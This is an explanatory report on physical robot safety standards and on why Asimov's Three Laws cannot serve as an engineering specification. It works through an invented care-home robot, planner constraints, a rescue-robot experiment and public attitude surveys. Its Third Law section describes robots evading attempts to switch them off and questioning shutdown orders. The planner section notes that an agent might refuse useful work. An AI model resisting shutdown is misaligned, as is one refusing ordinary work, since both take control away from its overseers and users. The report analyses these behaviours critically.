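# Safety standards for physical robots, and why Asimov's laws cannot serve as a specification

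## What a robot safety standard is

A robot safety standard is a published technical document that sets out what the people who build, install and run a robot must do to make it acceptably safe, and how others can check that they did it. Committees of engineers, officials, trade unionists, consumer representatives and others write these standards, and manufacturers use them when designing robots. The standards cover physical robots, such as welding arms in car plants, carts that move stock around warehouses, and machines that work among the public in shops, hospitals and homes. Any of these can crush a hand or knock a person over. Robot safety engineering mostly aims to make such injuries rare and, where they still happen, mild.

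The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. The American writer Isaac Asimov worked out his Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with the magazine editor John W. Campbell, and first printed them in 1942 in a short story called "Runaround". Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, reprints all three, which come to this:

- First Law: a robot "may not injure a human being" or, by failing to act, let one come to harm.
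- Second Law: it must do what people order it to do, unless obeying would break the First Law.
- Third Law: it must keep itself from being destroyed, so far as the other two laws allow.

In "Runaround", as The Conversation retells it, two humans on Mercury send a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch selenium, but a toxic gas near the selenium threatens to destroy it. Speedy approaches to obey the order, retreats to protect itself under the Third Law, and keeps circling until the humans trigger the First Law by putting their own lives in danger. Asimov wrote that there was "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws to provide the conflicts and uncertainties" that new stories needed, and Clarke considers the laws to have been mainly a literary device. They still reached engineers such as Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958 and traced his fascination with robots to reading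 Asimov as a teenager. But the laws make a poor specification, and Asimov did not write them as one. A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough for someone else to check.

From here on, this report uses the invented example of a care home robot that fetches and carries. It runs on wheels and stays upright without power. It weighs 60 kg, including one arm with a moving mass of 12 kg. It carries up to 2 kg and has a top speed of 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace. It works around staff, visiting children and frail residents.

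### Harm, hazard, risk and tolerable risk

Standards writers use a few ordinary words in a narrow sense. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, defines them. In it, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) tell committees how to write about safety.

*Harm* is injury or damage to health. (Guide 51 also includes damage to property and the environment, but the general machinery standard does not.) A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, so the care-home robot's moving arm is a hazard even if it has never touched anyone. *Risk* combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often a dangerous event occurs, and whether people can then avoid or limit the harm.

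The care home shows why it's useful to separate risk into its parts. If the arm swings out when it should not, a nurse can step back, but a resident with a walking frame may not be able to, and a knock that bruises the nurse could break the resident's hip. The hazard is identical, but the risk to the resident is much larger because harm is both more likely and more severe. ISO/IEC therefore ask drafters to give special consideration to "vulnerable consumers", people at greater risk because of, among other things, their age or their physical or mental condition. They also ask drafters to allow for *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means use that the supplier did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour, including that of children and the elderly. For example, the manufacturer has to plan for a visiting child who climbs onto the robot's base for a ride, even though this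 goes against the manual.

*Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. In the standards, *safety* means freedom from any risk above that level. Guide 51 describes the popular idea of "safe", protection from all hazards, as a misunderstanding. It recommends avoiding the word where it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Every product keeps some residual risk after its makers have taken measures to reduce it. A care-home robot that moves, for example, will always have some risk of hitting someone.

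Guide 51 lists factors to weigh in deciding what level of risk is tolerable: the values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, its suitability for its purpose, and cost. These factors do not produce a numerical limit, and drafters must review the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes a further reduction in risk affordable.

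This looseness is now holding up the revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machines, whose 2010 edition remains current until a new one is published. The second draft of the new edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), defines tolerable risk much as Guide 51 does, but adds that the level must at least meet legal requirements. According to IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), France objected that the definition is too vague and subjective, and that manufacturers might use the draft's diagram of risk assessment to accept risks they could have reduced. The draft failed in both the international and the European vote. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* reports that the third draft keeps the disputed diagram unchanged, and Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) gives 20 July 2026 as the start of its twelve-week ballot.

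The French worry seems reasonable, since a manufacturer who can interpret "the values of society" has an obvious interest in the answer. The second draft partly addresses this. According to a note to the definition, tolerable risk usually means the point at which further feasible measures would no longer reduce the risk significantly. The word "usually" leaves some room for argument, but on that reading the care-home robot's manufacturer could not stop making the robot safer just because it was about as risky as a tea trolley. If a soft cover on the arm would cut injuries noticeably at a reasonable price, the manufacturer would have to fit one.

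### How a voluntary document comes to bind people

ISO's *Consumers and Standards* describes a standard as a document, agreed by expert consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance, and that the committee has tried to consider every party's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not require unanimity. ISO is a network of national standards bodies, one per country, and it sorts the experts on its committees into seven groups, including industry (where it puts insurers), labour, consumers and testing bodies. An international standard takes about three years to write on average, and the members review it at least every five years. *What are Standards?*, from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA),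 warns that reaching consensus may leave a standard without some of the clarity or detail that particular groups wanted.

Standards are voluntary. ISO explains that a standard becomes mandatory when a regulator bases legislation on it, and then only in that regulator's jurisdiction. The legislation can cite a specific dated edition, whichever edition is current, or an official list of standards. With a list, which is the European Union's approach, authorities presume that a product that meets a listed standard also meets the law. A manufacturer there can usually comply another way, but must then show compliance without that presumption.

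In the United States, according to the Penn Program on Regulation (2022), federal agencies also rely on voluntary standards and incorporate them into binding law. They don't incorporate every standard. OSHA, the federal regulator of workplace safety, lists ISO 12100 and the American standard for industrial robots, R15.06, under a note that these are "NOT OSHA regulations" but provide guidance.

The care home can also bind the seller to a standard by naming it in the purchase agreement, whether or not any statute mentions that standard. Insurers can ask for conformity before they agree to cover a machine. After an accident, a judge or jury deciding whether the manufacturer took reasonable care may look to the relevant standard as evidence of what careful manufacturers do. Meeting the standard generally helps the manufacturer but doesn't settle the case. Together, these pressures make it hard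 to sell a robot that doesn't meet the standards for its kind, even where selling it is legal.

### Types A, B and C

One document could not cover both a bread slicer and a welding robot in useful detail, so the machinery committees write standards in layers, which ISO described in the draft of ISO 12100.

A type A standard gives concepts and design principles for all machinery. A robot manufacturer uses one such standard, ISO 12100, to list the hazards of a new design, estimate the risk from each and decide what to do about them. A type B standard covers one aspect of safety, such as noise or surface temperature, or one kind of safeguard. For example, a type B standard on pressure-sensitive protective devices applies to the pressure-sensitive bumper around the base of a mobile robot, as it would to such a device on any other machine. A type C standard gives detailed requirements for one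 kind of machine. The type C standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose first part covers the robot itself. Where a type C standard differs from a type A or type B standard, the type C standard takes precedence.

That order of precedence makes sense because the committee that writes a type C standard has already done much of the risk assessment for its kind of machine. ISO/IEC ask every committee to decide whether to carry out the risk assessment itself, for specific and known hazards, or leave it to the people who later use the standard. A manufacturer with no type C standard must start from the general principles and do far more of the assessment alone.

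The makers of the care-home robot cannot simply adopt ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, because it was written for factories. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions and reports that the first part of the new edition excludes robots for healthcare, service robots that interact with the public, and consumer products for the home.

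### Who carries which duty

Responsibility for a robot follows the stages by which it becomes a working installation. OSHA's technical manual for its inspectors distinguishes the industrial robot, the robot system and the application. The industrial robot is essentially an arm and its controller. The robot system also has a gripper or other tool on the end of the arm, and in the application that system works with conveyors, tables and other machines. The danger depends heavily on the application. OSHA notes that even a harmless-looking robot that lifts only 3 kg can do very dangerous work. The care-home robot lifts only 2 kg, but that is enough for a large jug of scalding water.

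The American standard R15.06, in its 2025 edition, follows the same stages. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), Part 1 covers the robot and is for its manufacturer. Part 2 covers the application and is for the integrator, the party that combines a robot with tools, workpieces and a site. Part 3 is for the user, normally the employer who runs the finished installation. The first two parts adopt ISO 10218. The Robot Report says experts from the United States and Canada worked on the third to cover user requirements that the ISO standards leave out. *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, by the law firm Orr & Reno, describes a similar division in the regulator's guidance. The manufacturer designs hazards out, the integrator provides safeguards such as emergency stops and guardrails, and the employer provides information, training and, where necessary,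 protective equipment.

One company can hold several of these roles. If the care-home robot arrives ready to work, gripper included, its manufacturer is also its integrator, and the home is the user. Roles can also change later. The draft of ISO 12100 notes that the "designer" of a machine can include a user who makes modifications that affect safety. So if the home's technician replaces the gripper with a heated tray, the home takes on a designer's duties for that change.

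A factory can rely on users to do their share of the safety work, because an employer can train workers and tell them to wear protective equipment. ISO/IEC caution that this may not be possible in homes and public places. A care home is in between, because its manager can train the staff but not a resident with dementia or a six-year-old visiting her grandfather. Protecting the resident and the child is therefore up to the robot's designer.

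### One requirement, set against the First Law

Suppose the robot is reaching for a cup when a resident leans into the path of its arm. The First Law forbids the robot from injuring her. It requires that outcome of every robot and for every kind of injury, but does not specify how to achieve it.

A standards committee would write something much narrower than Asimov's laws. ISO/IEC ask drafters who set performance requirements to list the risks they want to control, give a clear performance requirement for each control measure, and describe in detail how to verify it. They advise stating performance as a measurable value, and give the example of a required stopping distance of x metres for a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h.

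A requirement on this pattern for the care-home robot might be that, when a sensor detects a person within a set distance of the moving arm, a protective stop brings the arm to a standstill within x millimetres, from its highest speed and with a 2 kg load in the gripper. That stop is a *safety function*, meaning a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk, so the requirement also sets how reliable it has to be. This is usually given as a performance level, a grade from a to e tied to how often per hour the function may fail dangerously. To check the requirement, a tester loads the gripper, triggers the stop a stated number of times and measures how far the arm travels, while an assessor checks whether the circuit design and the failure data of its components support the claimed grade. Hartmann and colleagues describe Annex G of the 2025 edition of the industrial standard as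 a table for assessing compliance with the design and safety requirements.

An outsider with a measuring instrument can show that a manufacturer has failed such a requirement before any resident meets the robot. No comparable test exists for "may not injure". The requirement also accepts that the stop will sometimes fail and limits how often, whereas the First Law allows no failures. However, the standard covers less than the First Law because it addresses only the hazards that someone has listed and written requirements for. A robot can pass every test of its protective stop and still burn someone by spilling hot tea, and the standard won't address that injury if no requirement covers it.

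## Checking Asimov's laws as an engineering specification

The stopping requirement for the care-home robot is usable because it meets six conditions, which any other specification has to meet as well:

- Its terms are measurable, so two testers with the same robot get the same answer.
- It has a stated scope, so everyone knows which situations it covers.
- Engineers can meet it with technology that exists.
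- If it conflicts with another requirement, there is a way to settle which one gives way.
- Someone can test whether a given robot complies.
- A particular person or company has to answer for it if the robot does not comply.

The Three Laws partly meet the fourth condition, because each law yields to the ones above it. But that ranking doesn't resolve conflicts within a single law, and the laws do worse on the other five conditions.

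### The First Law

The law sets no threshold for the word "injure". A broken hip is an injury and a bruise probably is, but it's unclear whether the law covers a red mark left by the gripper, or the fright of a resident who turns round and finds the robot behind her. Clarke, who treated Asimov's fiction as a thought experiment in design, found very different readings of the word in the stories. In "Robbie", a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, treating that as the lesser harm. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as injury and so tells people what they want to hear.

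The law also makes no allowance for probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that the care-home robot makes 50 trips a day down the corridor with a cup of tea, and that each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. That is about 18,000 trips a year, or one injury every 55 years on average. A risk assessor might accept this, depending on how bad the injury would be. The First Law rules it out, because the risk is more than zero. Slowing from 1.0 m/s to 0.5 m/s would cut the 60 kg robot's kinetic energy from 30 joules to 7.5, so a collision would do less damage, but a frail resident could still lose her balance. Read strictly, the law therefore forbids the robot to move at all.

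The strict law doesn't allow the robot to stand still either. People can trip over a parked robot, and a thirsty resident who gets no drink may get up to fetch one and fall. P(harm | a) is the chance that somebody comes to harm when the robot takes action a, which can include doing nothing. The strict law permits only actions for which P(harm | a) = 0, and there are none in an occupied care home.

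A character in Asimov's *The Naked Sun* complains that the law really means a robot may do nothing that "to its knowledge" would injure someone. Adding those words would excuse a robot that serves a glass of milk without knowing that another robot has poisoned it, which happens in one of the stories. They don't solve the problem for the care-home robot, whose manufacturer knows that the risk is above zero. It would be better to read the law as an instruction to choose the action with the least expected harm. An engineer could program that, but only after someone had decided how a likely bruise for one resident compares with an unlikely broken hip for another. Clarke found the stories inconsistent on this trade-off.

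The inaction clause has no limit of distance, time or kind of harm. At any moment some resident is at risk of falling in a bathroom or choking on lunch, so a robot that followed the clause literally would have to patrol the building instead of fetching tea. But deleting the clause creates another hazard, as Asimov showed in "Little Lost Robot". The robots in that story may not injure people but need not protect them. One of them could let go of a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall. A standard would address this hazard with a separate requirement, such as that the gripper must keep hold of its load when the power fails.

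The First Law also assumes that the robot can always tell people from everything else. It allows no mistakes, and better detectors only reduce their number. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov*, a post by the rescue-robot researcher Robin Murphy, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it avoided people, when it was actually avoiding heat sources. Such a robot might steer round a radiator but drive into a resident wrapped in a thick blanket.

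Testing is no easier. In Asimov's "Evidence", a politician tries to expose an election candidate as a robot but can't do it from behaviour alone, because a robot bound by the laws acts much like a good human being. Similarly, an inspector who watched a robot behave well for a month would have some evidence of a low injury rate, but this would not establish that the robot contained a First Law, or that the law would hold in a new situation.

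### The Second Law

The Second Law requires a robot to obey "human beings" but does not rank them. In a care home, a resident with dementia might tell the robot to open the street door, a nurse might tell it to keep the door shut, and a six-year-old might tell it to go faster. Clarke notes that even the robot's owner has no priority, so anyone can countermand anyone else. In Asimov's later novels, two contradictory orders of roughly equal force can freeze a robot completely, a condition the characters call "roblock".

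A single order can also cause trouble. Clarke considers a robot told to do nothing until called. Asimov does not seem to have worked out whether the laws still operate while the robot waits. If they don't, a burglar could disable a robot security guard by telling it to wait, and a visitor could leave the care-home robot standing in a fire exit.

The exception for orders that conflict with the First Law can let a robot disobey an order to stop. If a nurse shouts "stop", the robot will keep going if it calculates that stopping would let someone come to harm, even if that calculation is wrong. This is why machines have emergency stop buttons, which work whatever the rest of the software has computed.

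A usable replacement for the Second Law would be a list of permissions. For example, care staff may send the care-home robot anywhere on the ground floor, residents may ask it for approved items, and anyone may stop it. The manufacturer and the home can agree on the list in advance, and a tester can check each entry. The manufacturer and the home still have to decide how the robot tells a nurse from a visitor (a badge might do), but that problem is well defined.

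### The Third Law

Taken literally, the Third Law is less dangerous than people sometimes suggest, because orders override it. If a nurse tells the robot to switch itself off, it must obey under the Second Law. But people may also try to stop a robot without giving it an order, by pulling out its battery, tipping it onto its side or reaching for the switch. If the robot doesn't count these actions as orders, and moving away would hurt nobody, the Third Law requires it to move away.

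A designer could fix this by treating every attempt to stop the robot as an order, but would then have to define an attempt. The ranking of the laws isn't fixed in the fiction either. Clarke reports that in Asimov's later novels, robots on some worlds have a stronger Third Law and would question an order to destroy themselves. In "Runaround", the robot Speedy circles endlessly because its strong drive for self-protection balances a weakly worded order.

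Self-protection is still worth having as an ordinary feature. The care-home robot should detect a staircase and avoid driving down it, because the robot is expensive and someone may be standing below. But the manufacturer has to design this feature so that it can never delay a stop.

### A planner with a list of things not to disturb

Two research groups tried to turn parts of the First Law into working rules, and both had to add much that Asimov left out.

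In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state of the world to a goal. They defined two kinds of constraint on the plan. Let W0 be the state of the world before the plan starts, Wj the state after step j, and Wn the final state.

- A plan satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* if every instance of condition C that is true in W0 is still true in Wj, for every step j.
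- A plan satisfies *restore(C)* if every instance of C that is true in W0 is true again in Wn, unless the goal itself requires it to be false.

A dont-disturb constraint always overrides a human order, and an order always overrides a restore constraint. In the care home, "the medicine cabinet is locked" could be a dont-disturb condition, so the robot would refuse to fetch a painkiller if that meant unlocking the cabinet. "The corridor door is closed" could be a restore condition. The robot would open the door to get through and close it afterwards, unless someone had told it to leave the door open.

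Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of that action with each dont-disturb constraint. In Weld and Etzioni's example, a software agent must free disk space without deleting any file that isn't backed up on tape. If deleting a file would break the constraint, the planner has up to four ways to respond. It can accept the action if the forbidden effect was already true at the start. If the effect occurs only under some condition, it can ensure that the condition doesn't hold. It can add a step that makes the action harmless, here by copying the file to tape first. Otherwise it must drop the action and look for another. The check takes little computation, since its running time grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraint, but the wider search for a safe plan can still take very long or never finish.

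A designer can write any number of these constraints without contradiction. They only forbid the robot to make changes, so a robot that does nothing satisfies them all. The strict First Law, by contrast, leaves the robot no permitted action. Weld and Etzioni avoided this problem by omitting the inaction clause. If a resident is already lying on the floor when the plan starts, "the resident is upright" is false in W0, so the constraint does not require the robot to help.

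They considered restoring the clause by extending the constraints to what other people do. They expected users to find this "extremely annoying", and warned that the agent might tidy up while someone was still working. In a complex world where the agent lacks complete information, it might also refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it might be able to prevent.

The guarantee also requires that the planner start with complete and correct information, that nothing but the robot change the world, and that every action have a completely predictable effect. None of these assumptions holds in a corridor with children in it, and Weld and Etzioni named weakening the assumptions of a static world and complete information as the most important open problem. Their planner also has no built-in definition of harm and protects whatever conditions a person has written down, so that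 person must decide what counts as harm.

### A robot that had to rescue others

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, took on the inaction clause directly. They imagined a robot and a human both heading towards a hole in the ground. The robot simulates each of its possible actions, predicts what would happen to itself and to the human, and scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). With four possible actions, the scores come out as follows:

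| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

The robot then uses a short rule to choose its action. If every action is equally safe for the human, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous to the human, which here means colliding with her.

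Winfield and colleagues say this appears to match the First Law "remarkably well". It matches only because they had already settled two questions that Asimov left open. They put harms on a numerical scale, and they allowed the robot to cause a small harm to prevent a large one, although the First Law's wording forbids both causing harm and allowing it through inaction. The score of 4 for a low-speed collision is also a guess about a typical person. If the care-home robot blocked a frail resident walking towards a staircase, the 60 kg machine might knock her down, and the right score could be much closer to 10.

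Although the law is worded as a duty, the robot weighs outcomes, possibly for a practical reason. Winfield's later Robohub article, *How ethical is your ethical robot*, explains that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, while it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties.

The researchers used small wheeled robots in a 220 by 180 cm arena with a virtual hole 60 cm square. Robot A was programmed with the rule. A second robot, H, served as a proxy human and drove straight towards the hole, which it could not sense. Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible actions for A, looking ten seconds ahead. In every run with one proxy human, A moved into H's path, and H's collision avoidance turned it away from the hole.

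Then the researchers added a second proxy human, H2, at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, robot A rescued one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times (42%). In a blog post of the same name, Winfield (2014) says that there was clearly time to rescue one of them, and that the videos showed why A failed. It sometimes "dithers", starting towards one proxy, then turning when it almost immediately detects the danger to the other. The program reassessed the situation every half second and did not commit A to its previous choice, so the robot could keep switching until it was too late to reach either.

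The 14 failures are weak evidence against rules in general, because an easy fix was available. Asimov's later robots choose at random between equally bad options and then stick to the choice, and a programmer could implement this in a few lines of code. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-break because they thought ethics, not engineering, should determine it. The experiment is better evidence that the First Law is incomplete, since the rule worked every time with one person but did not specify what to do with two.

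Filling the gap requires a value judgment, and choosing at random might not satisfy everyone. Sundvall, of the University of Helsinki, reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, on how people judge rescue decisions by robots and by humans, including a robot's decision to save an innocent victim of an accident. If innocence matters to the public, a robot that followed public opinion would have to know who caused the accident as well as who was in danger.

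Conditions in the experiment were also much easier than in a care home. An external camera system tracked the robots, the researchers told A where the hole was, and A's program assumed that H would keep going in a straight line. Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argues that it is more responsible to avoid placing robots in situations that demand moral competence than to keep working on robots capable of ethical behaviour. This seems right for the care-home robot. If two residents fall at once, it should stop, keep out of the way and call the staff, who can decide whom to help first.

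### Rules for people

Robin Murphy and her co-author David Woods, who studies how people work with automated systems, made a more basic objection in 2009. The First Law treats the robot as the party responsible for safety. Legally, however, a robot is a product. After an accident, people look for whoever designed it badly, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to supervise it. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* reprints the three laws that Murphy and Woods proposed instead, which in outline are:

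- People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots at work meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
- A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
- A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it hands over control smoothly and stays within the other two laws.

The replacement Second Law allows a robot to respond differently to the nurse and the six-year-old. The handover clause matters if the care-home robot gets stuck in a doorway, because the arm needs to stay still and the gripper needs to keep hold of the cup while a nurse takes over the controls. The replacements are uneven as specifications. "The highest legal and professional standards" leads an engineer to documents with numbers in them, but "smoothly" and "suits their roles" still need definitions.

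Murphy and Woods also argued that the technology of their time could not support Asimov's laws, but this part of their case is now dated. They wrote that commercial face recognition fell short in practice even when the person stood in a fixed position, and that machines could not take a meaningful part in open-ended conversation. Phones now unlock by recognising their owners' faces, and language models hold long conversations and can turn a loosely worded request into a list of steps for a robot. Their claim that robots can't recognise people *infallibly* still holds, because every detector eventually misses someone. Better language understanding doesn't fix the Second Law either. A robot could understand both the resident who wants the street door open and the nurse who wants it shut, and would still need a rule for deciding whom to obey.

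A British group went further and addressed all its rules to people. Boden, Bryson and colleagues drafted five principles in 2010 at a meeting held by two public research funders, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), and published them in *Principles of robotics* (2017). They reject Asimov's laws mainly because the humans who design and use robots must be the subjects of any law. They add that the laws don't work in practice, because a robot can't know every way a person might come to harm and even people get confused about what instructions mean.

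Under the EPSRC principles, these people should not design robots as weapons, except for national security, and should make robots that comply with existing law, including privacy law. Robots should be safe and secure, like other products. Designers should not use an illusion of emotions or intent to exploit vulnerable users, which matters in a home where some residents may mistake a robot for a friend. It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a public register like the one for cars.

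The Third Law has no counterpart. The group removed a phrase that would have let manufacturers or owners build "self-defence" into a robot, and concluded that a robot should never be armed to protect itself.

The EPSRC principles of robotics include a responsible party, which Asimov's laws lack, and the British standard BS 8611 incorporates them. They are not a specification either, and Boden and colleagues did not intend them as hard-and-fast laws. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, objects that the principles need to specify what "safety" means, and that telling manufacturers to make safe products is redundant because consumer law already does so.

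Her main example resembles the care-home robot. Suppose a hospital installs a robot that helps elderly patients drink, and it never spills, scalds or gives anyone too much. The patients are better hydrated, so some of them wet the bed, and staff may respond by fitting catheters, which can lead to lasting incontinence. Others fall on the way to the toilet. The robot causes these new injuries even though it has passed every test of its own operation.

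For that reason, Boddington doubts that naming one responsible person is realistic. The manufacturer of the care-home robot can test whether it spills tea, but only the home can notice that more residents have been falling at night since it arrived, so the two need to tell each other what they find.

### The case for fixed rules

Clarke's conclusion that nobody can reliably constrain robots by devising and applying a set of rules goes further than his evidence allows. He was analysing Asimov's stories, whose plots depended on the laws going wrong. Defenders of Asimov's approach can also fairly point to the advantages of fixed rules.

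People can read a rule before the robot runs. The rule in the rescue experiment fits into a few lines, and the care home's manager could read it and object that it doesn't cover two residents at once. A rule is also predictable, because anyone with the danger scores can work out which action the robot will choose. When robot A failed, the researchers could trace the failure to a particular gap and see how to fill it. This is harder with a *learned policy*, a controller that developers train on data without anyone writing out its behaviour as rules. Some developers have gone back to written rules, in the form of constitutions for robots driven by such policies.

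Engineers can also formally prove that a system follows explicit rules. Weld and Etzioni's planner guarantees that every plan it produces respects every dont-disturb constraint, for any goal a user might set. Testing could not establish this, because testers can try only a limited number of goals. The proof holds only within the planner's model of the world. If engineers prove that the care-home robot's arm never enters a space occupied by a person, they have proved it only for the people its sensors detect. The proof leaves them less to check, but they still have to measure how often the sensors miss someone.

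The best argument in defence of Asimov's laws is that safety standards also contain fixed rules, such as speed limits, that are just as rigid. If the manufacturer limits the care-home robot to 1.0 m/s, the limit holds even on the rare occasion when going faster would let the robot catch a falling resident. Engineers accept this loss because staff and residents can learn how a robot with a fixed limit moves, and because a robot that could break the limit for good reasons could also break it by mistake. So the problem with the First Law can't be that it is rigid.

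### What separates a speed limit from the First Law

The two rules differ in who has to obey them, whether their terms can be measured, and whether their scope is limited. Fixing the First Law in only one or two of these respects would not make it a usable specification.

Suppose first that the law were written for the manufacturer: "The manufacturer shall ensure that the robot does not injure a human being." Someone would then be accountable, roughly as under the EPSRC principle on safe products. Legislators also write broad duties like this, which can be useful because a court can decide after an accident whether a company did enough. But an engineer still can't tell from that sentence how fast the arm may move. Clarke's suggestion that designers could use the content of the laws as guidelines is useful in the same way, but it doesn't give the engineer a speed limit either.

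Adding a measurable term gives a requirement with a number and a responsible party, such as "The manufacturer shall keep the chance of any injury to anyone below one in a million per hour of operation." But "any injury to anyone" includes the resident who trips over the parked robot, the child who catches a finger in its wheel and the patient who falls at night because she drank more tea. A tester couldn't begin testing without knowing which hazards the figure covers and how to attribute an injury to the robot.

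A speed limit avoids this by covering very little. It applies to wheel speed on a level floor with a stated load, and a tester can check it in an afternoon with a tape measure and a stopwatch. If the robot exceeds the limit, the manufacturer has to fix it. The limit would be much less useful as a line of code that no one was responsible for. The robot might still obey it most of the time, but nobody would have to show that a worn sensor or a software update hadn't disabled it.

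Each such rule covers so little that a specification needs many of them. Engineers can write some from experience with other machines. For the rest, they have to find out what residents, families and staff expect the robot to protect them from, including experiences such as being startled or watched, which an engineer might not think of as injuries.

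## Turning public expectations into safety requirements

Suppose the manufacturer of the care-home robot asks a resident what she wants from it, and she says that it must never hurt anyone. Her answer describes *expected safety*, the protection she thinks she ought to have. Once the robot is at work, its *perceived safety* is how safe she feels near it, and its *measured safety* is how often and how hard it bumps into people. She may fear a robot with an excellent injury record, or feel at ease near a friendly-looking one whose gripper is slowly losing hold of a jug of hot water. Expectations help the manufacturer decide what the requirements should cover, but only measurements can show whether the robot meets those requirements.

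### What people tell pollsters

The closest match to the care-home robot is in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). The institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024 about eight technologies, including robotic care assistants that do physical tasks in hospitals and nursing homes. In separate questions, 55% saw these robots as beneficial and 58% were concerned about them. Respondents then ticked the concerns they shared on a list, including:

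- Patients would miss out on human contact (82%).
- The robot could hurt people (59%).
- Carers would lose their jobs (53%).
- It would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake (50%).
- An unreliable robot would delay urgent care (40%).

Only 24% of respondents had heard of such robots before, so most were judging a machine they had to imagine. A ready-made list also prompts worries that people might not have raised themselves. Engineers can use the percentages to decide which subjects the requirements should cover, but not how strict to be about each one.

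Larger surveys are vaguer. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) is based on interviews with 26,415 people across the European Union in April and May 2024. It found that 62% had a positive view of robots and AI at work, and national figures ranged from 86% in Denmark to 48% in Greece and Portugal. Fewer people supported wider use outside the workplace, with 48% for and 43% against. In total, 84% agreed that the technologies need careful management, four percentage points fewer than in 2017. The questions combined robots with AI, so a respondent could have been thinking of a welding arm or of software that sorts job applications.

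More recent polls separate robots from software, but companies with an interest in the subject paid for some of them. The technology vendor Hexagon commissioned one in several countries in 2026. According to Compare the Cloud's *Hexagon study finds 86% of adults want clear robot rules*, 63% of adults would be comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, but 45% would be in hospitals and clinics. Asked to choose between a human and a robot, 54% preferred the robot for carrying and delivering things and 12% preferred it for caregiving. The care-home robot carries and delivers things in a place where people receive care, so a resident might welcome or reject it depending on how the pollster described it.

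Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. University College Dublin's *Most willing to accept caregiving robots as solution to long-term care challenge* describes a survey of older adults, families, caregivers and developers about robots for care at home. Its headline result and Hexagon's 12% can both be true, because someone can be willing to accept a robot and still prefer a person. Attitudes may also have softened over time. Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots* cites a 2013 survey in which 90% said they would be uncomfortable with a robot caring for children or elderly parents.

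High comfort with a robot is not evidence that people consider it safe. *Men more willing than women to accept robot care in old age* (University of Oxford) reports that people were generally more comfortable with robots for elderly care in places that spent less on supporting old people, possibly because some of them had fewer alternatives. Comfort also seems to depend on how visible the robot is. *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) reports a US survey in which most people would be comfortable with robots in a grocery stock room, but only 39% with robots at the self-checkout.

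### How much safer than a person?

Polls rarely ask people how much risk they would accept. Researchers have studied that question in most detail for self-driving cars. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent surveyed people in South Korea and China in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. After exclusions, they had 549 responses from South Korea and 499 from China. They randomly assigned each participant to judge either human-driven or self-driving cars.

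Participants read statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes", with varying frequencies, and rated each risk from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers plotted the share of people who accepted a risk against the logarithm of its frequency. They could then read off the frequency that, say, half of each group would accept, and divide the figure for human drivers by the figure for self-driving cars. This gave them a multiple such as "twice as safe" without asking participants to name one.

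In South Korea, half the participants accepted about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but only about 1 per 450,000 from self-driving cars. Across acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, the accepted risk of death from human-driven cars averaged 5.5 times that from self-driving cars in South Korea and 4.7 times in China. Liu and colleagues summarise this as a demand for self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

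These answers are a poor guide to the risk people tolerate in practice. South Korea's rate of road deaths was about eight times the rate that half the participants accepted for human drivers, yet people there still travel by car. The ratio between the two groups' answers is probably more informative than the absolute figures, since both groups answered the same kind of question.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) discuss two possible psychological reasons for the extra demand. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on automated decisions. The other is illusory superiority, people's tendency to think themselves better than average. Someone who believes she drives unusually well will expect a car that matches the average driver to drive worse than she does.

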